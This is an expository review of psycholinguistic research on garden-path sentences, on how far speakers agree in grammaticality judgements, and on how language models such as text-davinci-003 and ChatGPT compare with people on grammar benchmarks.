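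Frazier and Rayner tested both principles by recording the eye movements of 16 students. The students read 16 sentences designed to test late closure and 16 designed to test minimal attachment, mixed with 72 others. Each test sentence had versions that fitted the preferred structure ("a mile this seems") and versions that contradicted it ("a mile seems"). The ambiguous phrase was either short or long, and none of the sentences had commas.

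The design separated three hypotheses. If readers build every possible structure at once, they should slow down in the ambiguous phrase. If they postpone the decision, they should slow down at the disambiguating words, whichever structure those words support. If they commit to the preferred structure, they should have trouble only with the versions that contradict it.

The results fitted early commitment. With long ambiguous phrases, students spent 68 milliseconds per letter on sentences that violated late closure and 50 on those that obeyed it. For minimal attachment, the figures were 61 and 45. Students did not slow down in the ambiguous phrase itself. In the long sentences that violated late closure, the average fixation (a pause of the eye on one spot) rose from 236 milliseconds just before the disambiguating words to 301 on first reaching them. In the matching sentences that obeyed it,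 the average rose only from 243 to 260. Readers reacted to the conflict when they first looked at the words that caused it.

Readers' eye movements also gave some evidence of how they repair a misreading. Frazier and Rayner considered whether readers start again from the beginning, work backwards step by step, or go directly to the source of the error. About half of all backward eye movements landed in the ambiguous phrase, and readers showed almost no sign of backtracking step by step. But some readers, three in particular, often read on to the end with long pauses and only then returned to the start, as if they knew that something was wrong but not what.

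Frazier and Rayner acknowledged that a theory in which readers consider several structures at once could fit their data if one structure was harder to reject than another. Constraint-based theories develop that idea. In the version Maryellen MacDonald, Neal Pearlmutter and Mark Seidenberg published in 1994, each structure gains or loses support as the reader encounters evidence of any kind. In "While the man hunted the deer", the object structure gets most of the support because the verb often takes an object, deer are likely prey and there is no comma. Readers have difficulty at "ran" because they must shift that support to a structure that had little. In terms of surprisal, the word had a low probability.

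If these theories are right, the verb and the plausibility of the first reading should change how badly a sentence misleads people. Nakamura and Arai (2012), in *Preservation of the Initial Analysis in Absence of Pragmatic Inference*, describe two studies that found this. Readers considered a reduced relative more readily when the first noun was unlikely to perform the action and likely to undergo it, as in "The crook arrested by the detective". They also had no difficulty with a sentence complement when the verb usually takes one. But Ferreira and Henderson (1990) found, in an eye-movement experiment and a word-by-word reading experiment, that information about the verb did not affect which structure readers chose first.

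Defenders of two-stage parsing can argue that a helpful verb speeds up the repair without guiding the first choice of structure. Reading times include both the choice and the repair, so this argument is hard to refute when the verb only reduces the difficulty. It is less convincing when the difficulty disappears, because a parser that always read the noun as an object first should take some extra time to revise that reading.

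Readers also find it harder to recover from a wrong structure the longer they have held it. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) found that people recover fairly easily from "While the man hunted the brown and furry deer ran into the woods" but not from the version with "the deer that was brown and furry". Both descriptions are long, but in the second the noun comes early, so the reader has already treated the deer as the hunted animal for several words when "ran" arrives. Arai and Nakamura (2016) found a similar effect in Japanese when they added optional phrases to the ambiguous part. They argue that this effect counts against both two-stage theories and theories based on frequency alone.

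### The reading that survives

These theories concern the structure a reader builds first and the moment it fails. Until about 2000, most researchers assumed that the reader then either corrected that structure completely or failed to understand the sentence. Ferreira and her colleagues suggested that people often stop once their interpretation is "good enough" for their purpose.

Applied to "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the proposal has four steps:

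1. The reader takes the deer as the object of "hunted".
2. "Ran" arrives and needs a subject.
3. The reader makes the deer its subject, which removes the obvious problem.
4. The reader should now give up the idea that the man hunted the deer, but often doesn't.

The reader is left believing that the deer ran away and that the man was hunting it. The sentence states only the first.

*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) tested this with five experiments on 128 students. In one, 36 students read each sentence at their own pace, then removed it from view and answered a question. After the short garden-path sentence about Bill and the deer, 28.6% answered "yes" to "Did Bill hunt the deer?" After a control sentence in which Bill hunted a pheasant and the deer ran into the woods, 10.7% did. When a description of the deer as "brown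 and graceful" followed the noun, the figures rose to 43.7% for the garden-path sentence and 16.3% for the control. When the deer in the short garden-path sentence was pacing in a zoo, only 11.1% answered "yes".

The students were about as confident in their wrong answers about the plausible garden-path sentences as in their right ones, so they weren't simply guessing. Their confidence in the wrong answers averaged 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Another 36 students, who saw the sentences one word at a time, made more errors but showed a similar pattern.

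Another possible explanation is that these readers never repaired the sentence at all. Christianson and colleagues tested this with 24 more students and sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". Averaged over two word orders in the ambiguous phrase, 62% wrongly said that Harry chewed the steak, but 88% correctly said that the steak fell. If the same people had answered both questions, at least half would have accepted both statements. However, each student answered only one question per sentence, so this overlap is inferred from averages.

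### Misreading or reasonable inference?

A serious objection to these results is that a reader could have parsed the sentence perfectly and still answer "yes". If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, it is sensible to suppose that he was hunting the deer.

Christianson and colleagues accepted that people draw this inference and tried to measure how much the garden path adds to it. They reversed the order of the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") or added a comma after the first verb. Both changes prevent the misreading but leave the inference just as reasonable.

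They also used verbs such as "dress", "bathe" and "shave". "The man hunted" doesn't specify what he hunted, but "Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself. A reader who has fully corrected a misreading of "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" therefore has no unstated object to identify as the baby. The table shows the percentage of wrong "yes" answers from two groups of 16 students.

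| Version | Verbs like "hunt" | Verbs like "dress" |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path, first group | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| Clauses reversed, first group | 49.0% | 12.5% |
| Garden path, second group | 71.9% | 57.3% |
| Comma added, second group | 41.7% | 11.5% |

The objection is largely right about "hunt". Between 40% and 50% of answers were "yes" even when nothing in the sentence encouraged a misreading, and the garden path added only 26 to 30 percentage points. With "dress", the garden path added 46 to 53 points to a baseline of about 12%. Inference alone can't explain that increase, because readers could draw the same inference from the reversed and punctuated versions.

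A larger recent experiment supports the same division. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked each participant one question about one sentence, with ten people for each of the 456 combinations. The difference between the garden-path order and the reversed order fell just short of statistical significance for plausible pairs such as the man and the deer, but it was very large for verbs like "wash" and verbs like "drop", both of which are complete without an object. Plausibility had a stronger effect than structure. Amouyal and colleagues concede that the accurate answer to the question about the deer is "Not necessarily", though they scored "no" as correct.

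Given that concession, the 13.3% accuracy reported above for object-or-subject sentences is a poor estimate of how often people fail to parse them. The figure comes from the sentences with verbs like "hunt", for which many readers would say "yes" anyway.

A question can also mislead by repeating the wrong reading. "Did Anna dress the baby?" makes the baby the object again and may revive a structure the reader had discarded. Patson, Darowski and colleagues (2009), in *Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences*, avoided this by asking 50 students to paraphrase 24 sentences from the 2001 study. A typical half-repaired answer was "Anna bathed the baby and it spit up on the bed". Such answers made up 72% of paraphrases when the sentence had no comma and 29% when it did.

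A paraphrase of a sentence with a verb like "hunt" can include an inference, just as an answer can, so reflexive verbs are again the better test. With reflexive verbs, the share of half-repaired paraphrases fell from 74% without the comma to 19% with it. People still sometimes wrote "Anna bathed the baby" after a clearly punctuated sentence. They typed from memory after the sentence had disappeared, and some may have remembered the words but not the comma.

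Two other methods avoid asking people about the sentence. Patson and colleagues describe an experiment by Roger van Gompel and others in which people read "While the man was visiting the children…" with or without a comma, then completed a fragment about a doctor visiting. After reading the version without a comma, they more often named someone the doctor was visiting. The discarded structure was evidently still available, but the result doesn't show what people thought the first sentence meant.

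Nakamura and Arai used sentences whose first and final readings cannot both be true. In Japanese, the words for "baby", "milk" and "spilled" first suggest that the baby spilled the milk. The next word is "actress", and the full sentence means that the baby stared at the actress who spilled the milk, so the baby did not spill it. When the ambiguous phrase was long, readers chose the wrong person 7.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% when the drink was champagne, which a baby is less likely to spill. When the phrase was short, the difference was not reliable.

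The Japanese error rate is far below the 57% to 66% for "dress". The lingering first reading may be weaker when it contradicts the correct one, or these Japanese sentences may be easier to repair. The comparison with champagne also does not rule out the possibility that readers who lose track of who did the spilling guess the baby because babies spill milk.

### A faulty structure or a stubborn memory

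Even a clear misreading doesn't show where the repair went wrong. Christianson and colleagues favoured the explanation that readers leave the structure incomplete, so that "the baby" becomes the subject of the new clause but remains the object of the old one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) proposed instead that readers build the correct structure but fail to erase the earlier one.

The evidence came from eye movements on sentences such as one beginning "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". Readers can at first take David's mother to be the person telephoned, but a comma after "telephoned" prevents this. With or without the comma, readers slowed down at "himself", which doesn't match "David's mother", so they must have made that phrase the subject of "grew". In a second experiment, a sentence first appeared to mean that Frank was drying a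 truck, but it meant that he was drying himself. Readers slowed down at "himself" in the next sentence, which suggests that the truck reading was still active.

Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *Lingering misinterpretation of garden-path sentences and structural representation*, ask whether readers who misread these sentences have built the wrong syntax or still remember an intermediate meaning. Ceháková and Chromý summarise a later account of the problem, in which Huang and Ferreira found that readers slowed down at a mismatched pronoun whether they answered correctly or not. But Huang and Ferreira pointed out that a reader needs only the second clause to notice the mismatch. The reader could hold two pieces, "the bank manager telephoned David's mother" and "David's mother grew worried", without combining them into one grammatical sentence. The existing results fit both explanations.

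Ceháková and Chromý doubt that one explanation fits all readers. In four reading experiments in Czech, they asked both yes-or-no questions and open ones such as "What did the policeman do?" Most answers indicated a coherent and correct interpretation, but some people kept conflicting interpretations of different parts of the sentence, and others never reached a coherent one. Chromý's earlier Czech study also found that garden-path sentences increased errors about readings that no part of the sentence had ever supported. Some wrong answers therefore come from general confusion, and researchers who ask only about the first reading will count those answers as evidence that people kept it.

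### Differences between readers and the effect of practice

People with more working memory may sometimes make more garden-path errors. Titus von der Malsburg and Shravan Vasishth tracked the eye movements of Spanish readers as they read sentences in which a clause beginning with "when" could describe either the time of speaking or the event spoken about. According to Frances's summary, readers with high memory scores more often committed to one structure and so had more errors to repair, while readers with low scores more often left the choice open and avoided the repair. An average over both groups would hide this difference.

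Reading experience could instead explain such results. MacDonald and Morten Christiansen argued in 2002 that the usual memory test, in which people read sentences and remember their last words, also measures skill with language. People who read a lot have seen more reduced relatives and may also do better on the test. A correlation between memory scores and garden-path errors therefore can't show whether memory or reading experience accounts for the errors.

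Researchers can more easily control what people read within a single session. In 2013, Alex Fine and colleagues reported that the slowdown at the disambiguating word shrank as people read more reduced relatives. Practice could explain part of that decline, because people press the button faster as a reading experiment goes on, and every difference between conditions gets smaller. A later attempt to replicate the result failed, and Grusha Prasad and Tal Linzen concluded in 2021 that the syntactic part of the effect exists but takes many participants to detect.

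Practice can strengthen the wrong structure too. Michael Kaschak and Arthur Glenberg taught people the regional construction "This meal needs cooked", which means "This meal needs to be cooked". Those people afterwards read "This meal needs cooked vegetables" faster than others did. Kaschak and Glenberg suggest that during training people first took "cooked" as describing something still to come, and that this abandoned structure remained available.

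Experimenters have to decide whether to measure readers' accuracy on their first garden-path sentence or their average accuracy over a session. Amouyal and colleagues showed each person one test sentence to avoid learning effects, whereas each student in Christianson and colleagues' first two experiments read 28 garden-path sentences.

### What the measurements capture

A slow reading time at "ran" shows that something there was hard to process, but it doesn't by itself show that the reader had built the wrong structure, since people also read unexpected words slowly. Fujita (2021), in *On the parsing of garden-path sentences*, argued that earlier studies had not established that misreading causes the slowdown, and reported an experiment that found both an initial misreading and the resulting slowdown.

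Eye tracking shows what readers do and in what order, but its measures can conflict. When Nakamura and Arai tracked the eyes of Japanese readers, the condition they expected to be hardest had the shortest first visit to the words after the disambiguating noun, because readers left early to reread, which they did 42% of the time. Boland (2004) argues that such conflicts are useful because they test researchers' assumptions about what each measure reflects. Some of the students in Frazier and Rayner's study paused at the disambiguating words and then read on, apparently having revised the structure without rereading.

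Neither method reveals the meaning a reader ends up with. Questions can, if they are about the part the reader may have misunderstood. Frazier and Rayner occasionally asked questions about arbitrary details, and the students they tested were "virtually always correct". Readers could likewise answer "Was the steak juicy?" correctly after misreading the sentence about Harry. Yes-or-no questions have a further weakness, because people tend to say "yes", which is the wrong answer to most questions about the first reading.

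Zhiying Qian and colleagues combined the methods on the sentences about hunting and dressing. Frances reports that people who answered correctly spent no longer on the disambiguating words than people who answered wrongly. A brain response that the experimenters took as a sign of reanalysis was also no larger before correct answers than before wrong ones. The plausibility of the wrong reading predicted the answers better than either measure of effort.

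## How far speakers agree on which sentences are grammatical

In most experiments on centre-embedded and garden-path sentences, the researcher decides in advance that a sentence is grammatical and then measures how much difficulty people have with it. Linguists cannot inspect the grammar in a speaker's head, so that decision rests on judgements. They ask people, often only themselves, how good a sentence sounds, and infer the rules from the answers. Researchers use the same judgements to decide whether a language model is right or wrong about grammar.

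### Four ways of asking

Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, treat acceptability as a perception, like loudness or pain. A speaker can report it, but an experimenter can't measure it directly, and the report depends on the question asked.

| Method | What the speaker does | What the answers leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Accepts or rejects one sentence | Where each speaker draws the line, and whether the grammar draws one there |
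| Rating scale | Gives one sentence a score, often from 1 to 7 | Whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5 |
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two sentences | Whether both are good or both are bad |
| Magnitude estimation | Scores a sentence against a reference sentence worth 100 | Whether a score of 200 really means "twice as acceptable" |

Linguists took magnitude estimation from research on the senses, hoping it would give acceptability a unit of measurement. Jon Sprouse tested this in 2011 and found that people could not judge one sentence to be, say, one and a half times as acceptable as another. Schütze and Sprouse suggest that this may be because acceptability has no zero point. People in these experiments mostly use a few round numbers, as they would on an ordinary rating scale.

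Some people rate sentences more harshly than others. To correct for this, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores and divide by the spread of those scores. If one speaker really does accept more sentences than another, the correction removes that difference too.

Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, tested how stable acceptability judgements are. They collected judgements on 150 pairs of sentences from linguistics articles, using groups of about 130 people, and repeated the tests. With a rating scale, the verdict changed on 11 pairs when the same people answered again later in the session, and on 17 when a new group answered. When people had to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair, the figures were 13 and 15. Every change was between a clear preference and no clear preference, so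 no preference was reversed.

Speakers can disagree about a sentence even when the average judgement is stable. If 60% of speakers prefer one sentence and 40% prefer the other, a second large sample will show roughly the same split, so the experiment will replicate despite the disagreement. Individual answers can also be less steady than the average. Schoenmakers (2025), in *How a simple increase in the number of items*, found only moderate reliability for individual participants in experiments on islands, which are structures that a speaker can't take a phrase out of to form a question. For example, English speakers can say "A story about Ben annoyed Mary", but "Who did a story about annoy Mary?" sounds wrong because the questioned phrase comes from inside the subject.

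### The dispute over linguists' own judgements

Most published judgements do not come from experiments. Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, complained that the usual evidence for a syntactic claim was the author's own judgement of a single sentence or pair, sometimes backed by an informal poll of colleagues. The particular words in the example might cause the difference, and a linguist who knows which answer would support the theory may be biased towards it. For instance, several theories relied on the claim that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?", but experiments did not support this claim.

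In a reply, Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff accepted that bias was a danger but objected that the experiment lacked a control. "What who carried last week" sounded worse to them than "what who carried when", so the third question word might help after all. They argued that no amount of data makes up for a missing comparison, and that testing every judgement statistically "would cripple linguistic investigation", especially in languages whose speakers are hard to reach. Their point about controls is sound, but they again relied on their own judgement to support it.

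Neither side in the debate over linguists' judgements knew how often those judgements fail. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 English data points in a popular textbook on 440 people with no stake in the theory, and the results confirmed at least 98% of them. But textbook examples are mostly ones that linguists had already found convincing. For a harder test, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, drew sentence pairs at random from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They wrote eight versions of each pair and tested 149 pairs on 936 people, using three methods, each with a third of the participants.

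In the forced-choice task, people significantly preferred the same sentence as the linguist in 141 pairs, or 95%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Other combinations of task and statistical test gave figures from 85% to 99%. In two pairs, people preferred the sentence the linguist had rejected, whichever method the experimenters used. For example, one linguist had accepted "There is likely to appear a man" and rejected "There is likely a man to appear", but participants preferred the second.

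Sprouse and colleagues warn that when a linguist and untrained readers disagree about a sentence, the disagreement doesn't show who is right. The linguist may have been biased, or the readers may have misread an unusual sentence. Even when they agree, both could be making the same error, such as mistaking an implausible sentence for an ungrammatical one.

Agreement was lower for single sentences than for pairs. Sprouse and colleagues looked for the cut-off on the rating scale that best separated the sentences linguists had accepted from those they had rejected. The best cut-off still misplaced 27 of 285 sentences, nearly 10%. Some of these errors may arise because linguists set different thresholds for accepting a sentence, which is a reason to prefer pairs.

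### Clear cases and marginal ones

The contrasts that linguists use to decide between theories are often much smaller than the one between "The cat ate the rat" and "Rat cat ate the is", where everyone prefers the first. In *SNAP judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016) tested another 100 pairs from the same journal. Participants chose the linguist's preferred sentence more than 90% of the time in 52 pairs, and more than 75% of the time in 81. In six pairs they leaned towards the other sentence. Preferences ranged continuously from overwhelming to absent, with no gap separating grammatical contrasts from marginal ones.

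These figures are slightly biased towards agreement. Mahowald and colleagues excluded participants who chose the linguist's sentence less than 60% of the time, reasonably assuming that they weren't paying attention, but this rule would also exclude an attentive person who disagreed with the linguists.

Linguists' judgements were mostly reproducible in these studies, so the critics' worst fears were wrong. But Mahowald and colleagues point out that if 5% of judgements fail and an average paper has 33 English examples, the average paper contains between one and two doubtful ones. For a contrast that a linguist already thinks is clear, they propose a quick check in which five people each judge a different example. If all five agree with the linguist, the linguist can be 95% confident that at least three quarters of speakers would too.

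English may also be a favourable case, because so many readers of the journals speak it and can object to a bad example. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, chose published Hebrew and Japanese contrasts that they found questionable and asked 76 Hebrew and 98 Japanese speakers to rate them. About half of the contrasts failed to replicate. Because they were chosen for looking questionable, that proportion isn't an error rate for either language, but it shows that doubtful judgements get published and that a linguist who speaks the language can often spot them.

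### When native speakers really differ

A 60–40 split may arise because every speaker is unsure and leans slightly towards one sentence, or because two groups of speakers are each certain but disagree. Percentages alone don't distinguish these cases.

Dialects produce the second kind of split. Many speakers in the southern United States say "I might could help you", which most other English speakers reject. Language change does the same between generations. Around 1800, "The house is building" was the ordinary way to say that builders were working on it, and some nineteenth-century grammarians condemned the newer "The house is being built". In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) found a similar division over singular "themselves", which one group of participants consistently accepted and another rejected.

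Ewa Dąbrowska has argued that speakers of the same dialect can also differ in their command of grammar, partly because of education. In 1997 she asked lecturers, students, porters and cleaners at a Scottish university questions about sentences such as "Paul noticed that the fact that the room was tidy surprised Shona". This sentence has a clause nested inside the subject of another clause. People with more education answered more questions correctly. In 2010, James Street and Dąbrowska found differences even on short sentences. Postgraduates almost always matched passives and sentences such as "Every bowl has a fish in it" to the right picture, while people who had left school early made more errors on passives and many more on sentences with "every".

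Training studies count against the idea that the less educated participants knew the grammar but had less practice at taking tests or less working memory. After Street and Dąbrowska gave the low scorers a short lesson on one of the constructions, their scores on it improved, and most of the gain lasted for weeks. In 2001, Ngoni Chipere worked with school students who had done badly on sentences like the one about Paul and Shona. Memory training helped them recall the sentences but not understand them, whereas comprehension training improved both. This suggests that they recalled the sentences poorly because they lacked a way of analysing them. But a lesson on a construction also teaches people what the experimenter wants, so Street and Dąbrowska's result doesn't prove that the low scorers lacked the knowledge beforehand.

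If Dąbrowska is right, the human baseline on complex syntax depends on who takes the test. Experimenters often recruit students, who would set a higher baseline than a sample of the whole population.

### Is grammaticality a matter of degree?

Acceptability ratings form a continuum, but that doesn't prove that grammaticality does too. Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in 2017 that the simplest explanation is that grammaticality is graded and speakers' knowledge of language is probabilistic. They machine-translated ordinary English sentences into other languages and back, which damaged them to different degrees, and asked people to judge the results. The average scores ranked the sentences in much the same way whether people had two options, four options or a sliding scale, and many sentences scored in the middle.

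Graded ratings of sentences aren't decisive evidence that grammaticality is itself graded, because people may use a graded scale simply because an experimenter offers one. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of "odd number" than others, although they know that every whole number is either odd or even. Lau and colleagues tested this explanation by also asking people to judge numbers as odd or even and to judge body weight. The ratings of sentences were spread out like those for weight, while those for numbers bunched at the two ends of the scale.

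Their control shows that the rating scale alone doesn't produce the gradience, but it doesn't show that the gradience comes from the grammar. Evelina Leivada and Marit Westergaard (2020) hold that acceptability has many degrees while grammaticality is all-or-nothing, and that a sentence can be grammatical but unacceptable, as with deep nesting, or ungrammatical but acceptable, as with the missing-verb effect. If memory, plausibility and word frequency all affect how a sentence sounds, ratings would form a continuum even with a sharp boundary in the grammar.

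Average ratings can't settle whether grammaticality is sharp or graded, because both theories predict the same curve. A defender of sharp grammaticality needs independent evidence that memory load or implausibility lowers a particular rating, as there is for centre-embedding. Otherwise Christiansen and Chater's objection to unlimited competence applies here too. The missing-verb effect is a problem for the graded theory, because a grammar that follows what people accept must count a sentence with too few verbs as fairly grammatical.

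### One label per sentence

Benchmarks for language models give every sentence or pair a single correct answer, so they don't show how far speakers agree. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, or CoLA (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2019), contains over 10,000 English sentences from linguistics publications, each with the author's verdict reduced to acceptable or unacceptable. The minimal pairs in BLiMP come from templates that linguists wrote. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from grammar books, following the official standard and leaving out dialect. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,761 Quebec-French pairs built from the website of the province's language authority, which tells the public what is correct.

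| Benchmark | How often one person matches the label | How often the majority of a panel does |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 86% | 87% |
| BLiMP | 89% | 96% |
| Irish-BLiMP | 90% | not reported |
| QFrBLiMP | not reported | 88% (mean of 20 phenomena) |

The difference between the columns helps to explain the disagreements. On BLiMP, a majority vote removes most of them, so they were largely isolated mistakes. On CoLA, a vote among five linguistics PhD students removed few. If the students had disagreed with the labels independently, their majority would have matched the labels on about 98% of the sentences. It matched on 87%, so the students mostly disagreed with the labels on the same sentences, and a model that scored 100% would disagree with their majority on the other 13%. BLiMP's figure is high partly because it includes a type of sentence only if most people agreed with the label on at least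 four of five sample pairs.

McGiff and colleagues report that their three native speakers agreed with one another 77% of the time. Three people who were each 90% accurate, and whose errors were independent, would all give the same answer on 73% of pairs. Slips could therefore account for nearly all the disagreement, as one would expect when the pairs exclude dialect differences.

Suppose speakers really do disagree, splitting 60 to 40 on every pair in a test, and the benchmark counts the majority's choice as correct. A random speaker matches the label 60% of the time. Two random speakers agree 52% of the time, because both take the majority side in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both take the minority side in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). A model with a perfect score agrees with a random speaker 60% of the time, more often than speakers agree with each other.

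A model that always picks the answer most speakers prefer gets a perfect score, but the meaning of that score depends on why speakers disagree. If every speaker wavers, typical speakers score around 60%, and a model that answers like one of them will score far below the perfect model. If the split is between two dialects, speakers of the larger one score 100% and speakers of the smaller one score zero, so the perfect model does answer like a native speaker, but only of the larger dialect.

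### When models beat the human baseline

Beauchemin and colleagues gave 77 models the usual minimal-pair test on the Quebec-French sentences. They write that many leading models beat the human baseline by 20% or more on tasks such as island constraints, but their detailed results for eleven models are more mixed. Three of the eleven beat people by at least 20 points on subject islands, as in the example about Ben and Mary. On adjunct islands, where the phrase comes out of an optional clause such as one beginning with "because", the largest lead was 10 points. None of the eleven beat people on islands formed by embedded questions.

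The widest margin on subject islands was between Gemma-2-9b, a small Google model that scored 98%, and people, who scored 75%. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that models apply an abstract rule more precisely than people, who may be distracted by plausibility. But the human score is based on the majority vote of twelve undergraduates, marked against the language authority's answers. Voting should have removed most careless errors, yet the majority still disagreed with the official answer on 15 of 60 pairs.

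The twelve also agreed with each other much less on subject islands than elsewhere. On average, 75% of them sided with the group's vote, compared with 96% on the choice between the verb endings "-é" and "-er". If they had split three to one in favour of the official answer on every pair, their vote would have gone against it on only about 3% of pairs. For the vote to go against it on 25%, they must have been almost evenly divided, or have leaned against the official answer, on many pairs. On those pairs, the model's lead over people measures its agreement with the language authority.

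Results from another model, CamemBERT-large, raise doubts about whether a model needs a rule about islands to score well on them. It scored 93% on subject islands and 100% on adjunct islands, but only 39% on verb inflection, where guessing would give about 50%. CamemBERT was trained to fill gaps in text, so its word-by-word probabilities are a poor measure of what it has learned about grammar. These probabilities still favour the official answer in most island pairs, which suggests that the two sentences in many pairs differ in some simpler way, such as length or word frequency.

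Some newer benchmarks keep more of the human data. According to McGiff and colleagues, the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL includes ratings on a seven-point scale from at least 30 native speakers for each type of contrast, as well as reading times. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether a model's preference is weak on the same pairs that divide people.

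## Asking people and models whether a sentence is grammatical

A researcher can ask a language model whether a sentence is grammatical, just as an experimenter asks a person, or can look at the probability the model assigns to the sentence. In 2023 and 2024, two groups tried these methods on the same 80 English sentences. One group concluded that the models could barely tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the other concluded that the models generalise about grammar much as people do.

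### Eighty sentences, ten times each

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) covers eight phenomena, including centre-embedding, comparisons, subject-verb agreement and the order of adjectives, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the researchers asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They repeated every sentence ten times in random order, which gave 800 answers per model.

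Eighty native speakers of English answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. Each person judged sentences for only one phenomenon, so ten people judged each phenomenon. Dentella and colleagues excluded another 14 people who made mistakes on check sentences such as "Red is new door the". The median participant finished 110 sentences in about nine minutes, or roughly five seconds per sentence.

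Half of the test sentences were grammatical, so the first two columns of figures below determine the other two.

| Model | Correct overall | Answered "yes" | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

A program that always answered "yes" would score 50%, and text-davinci-003 did little better. People and models did not differ reliably on the grammatical sentences, but people were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

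The models also changed their answers when a sentence was repeated. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. When text-davinci-002 judged ungrammatical sentences, one answer did not predict the next. Counting only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence did not help, because the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85%. People changed their answers less on ungrammatical sentences and became more accurate as the sentences were repeated.

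Dentella and colleagues argue that a model can't get tired or distracted, so its answers should be at least as stable as a person's. But they ran the models on default settings, under which the program picks each answer at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, two successive answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), although nothing in the model has changed. This variation reflects the models' uncertainty and doesn't show that they applied a rule on one occasion but not the next.

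### Sentences that mislead people too

The ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences each lack a verb. One begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman" and ends "was stolen later", without the middle verb, "won", that should link the athlete to the trophy. Dentella and colleagues took this material from Gibson and Thomas's experiment on the missing-verb effect, in which many people accept a sentence that lacks its middle verb. A model that accepts the trophy sentence is therefore marked wrong for an answer that many people give.

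Hu and colleagues calculated that the people in this experiment were right on 47.1% of the centre-embedded sentences, which is close to guessing. For these sentences, that contradicts a later paper by Dentella and colleagues, which summarised their 2023 result as showing that people notice violations even in sentences that are hard to parse.

Comparisons can mislead people in a similar way. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) discusses "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what is being compared. The test included sentences of this kind, such as "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did", for which "yes" was the wrong answer.

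Even some of the labels on the grammatical sentences are open to question. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that sticklers would reject one of their complete centre-embedded sentences because it uses "who" instead of "whom".

None of this excuses the models' poor overall scores. Word-order violations don't create the same kind of illusion, and the models did no better than chance on ungrammatical sentences for seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was agreement, where a nearby plural noun can lead people to make errors like "The key to the cabinets are on the table".

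### The same sentences in pairs

In their 2024 reanalysis, Hu and colleagues matched each of the 80 sentences with another to form a minimal pair, then checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability. The two davinci models always or nearly always gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, except on centre-embedding. When asked, text-davinci-003 had answered that most of the ungrammatical sentences were grammatical, yet it gave them lower probabilities than their correct versions.

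Centre-embedding may be an exception partly because the comparison can favour shorter sentences. Hu and colleagues added up the surprisal of every word, and a sentence without its verb has one word fewer to add. If "won" has a surprisal of 8 bits, the complete trophy sentence gets the lower total only if its other words add up to more than 8 bits less than the same words in the sentence without "won". A model's surprisal could therefore rise where the verb is missing and still be lower in total for the shorter sentence.

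Hu and colleagues also compared the difference in surprisal within each pair with the share of people who accepted the sentence. The correlations were −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, negative because people accepted a sentence less often when the model assigned it a higher surprisal than its partner. However, the calculation pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model that assigned every grammatical sentence a lower surprisal than its partner, by the same margin each time, would also produce a substantial correlation without matching any finer differences in human judgement.

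Later studies provide better evidence of a finer match. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) used the pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* that Sprouse, Mahowald and their colleagues had tested on people. They always subtracted the partner's score from the grammatical sentence's, and found that pairs with larger gaps in human ratings tended to have larger gaps in probability. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) examines the alternation between "She gave him the book" and "She gave the book to him". It reports a correlation of 0.79 between surprisal differences in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B and human ratings of 80 verbs.

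In their 2024 reanalysis, Hu and colleagues also questioned the human answers. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's errors mainly to lapses such as fatigue and hitting the wrong key, while allowing for some differences between speakers. But on singular "themselves", one group of participants followed the test's labels and the other accepted every sentence in the set, which Hu and colleagues took as a real difference in usage. They also noted that 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the test counts as ungrammatical.

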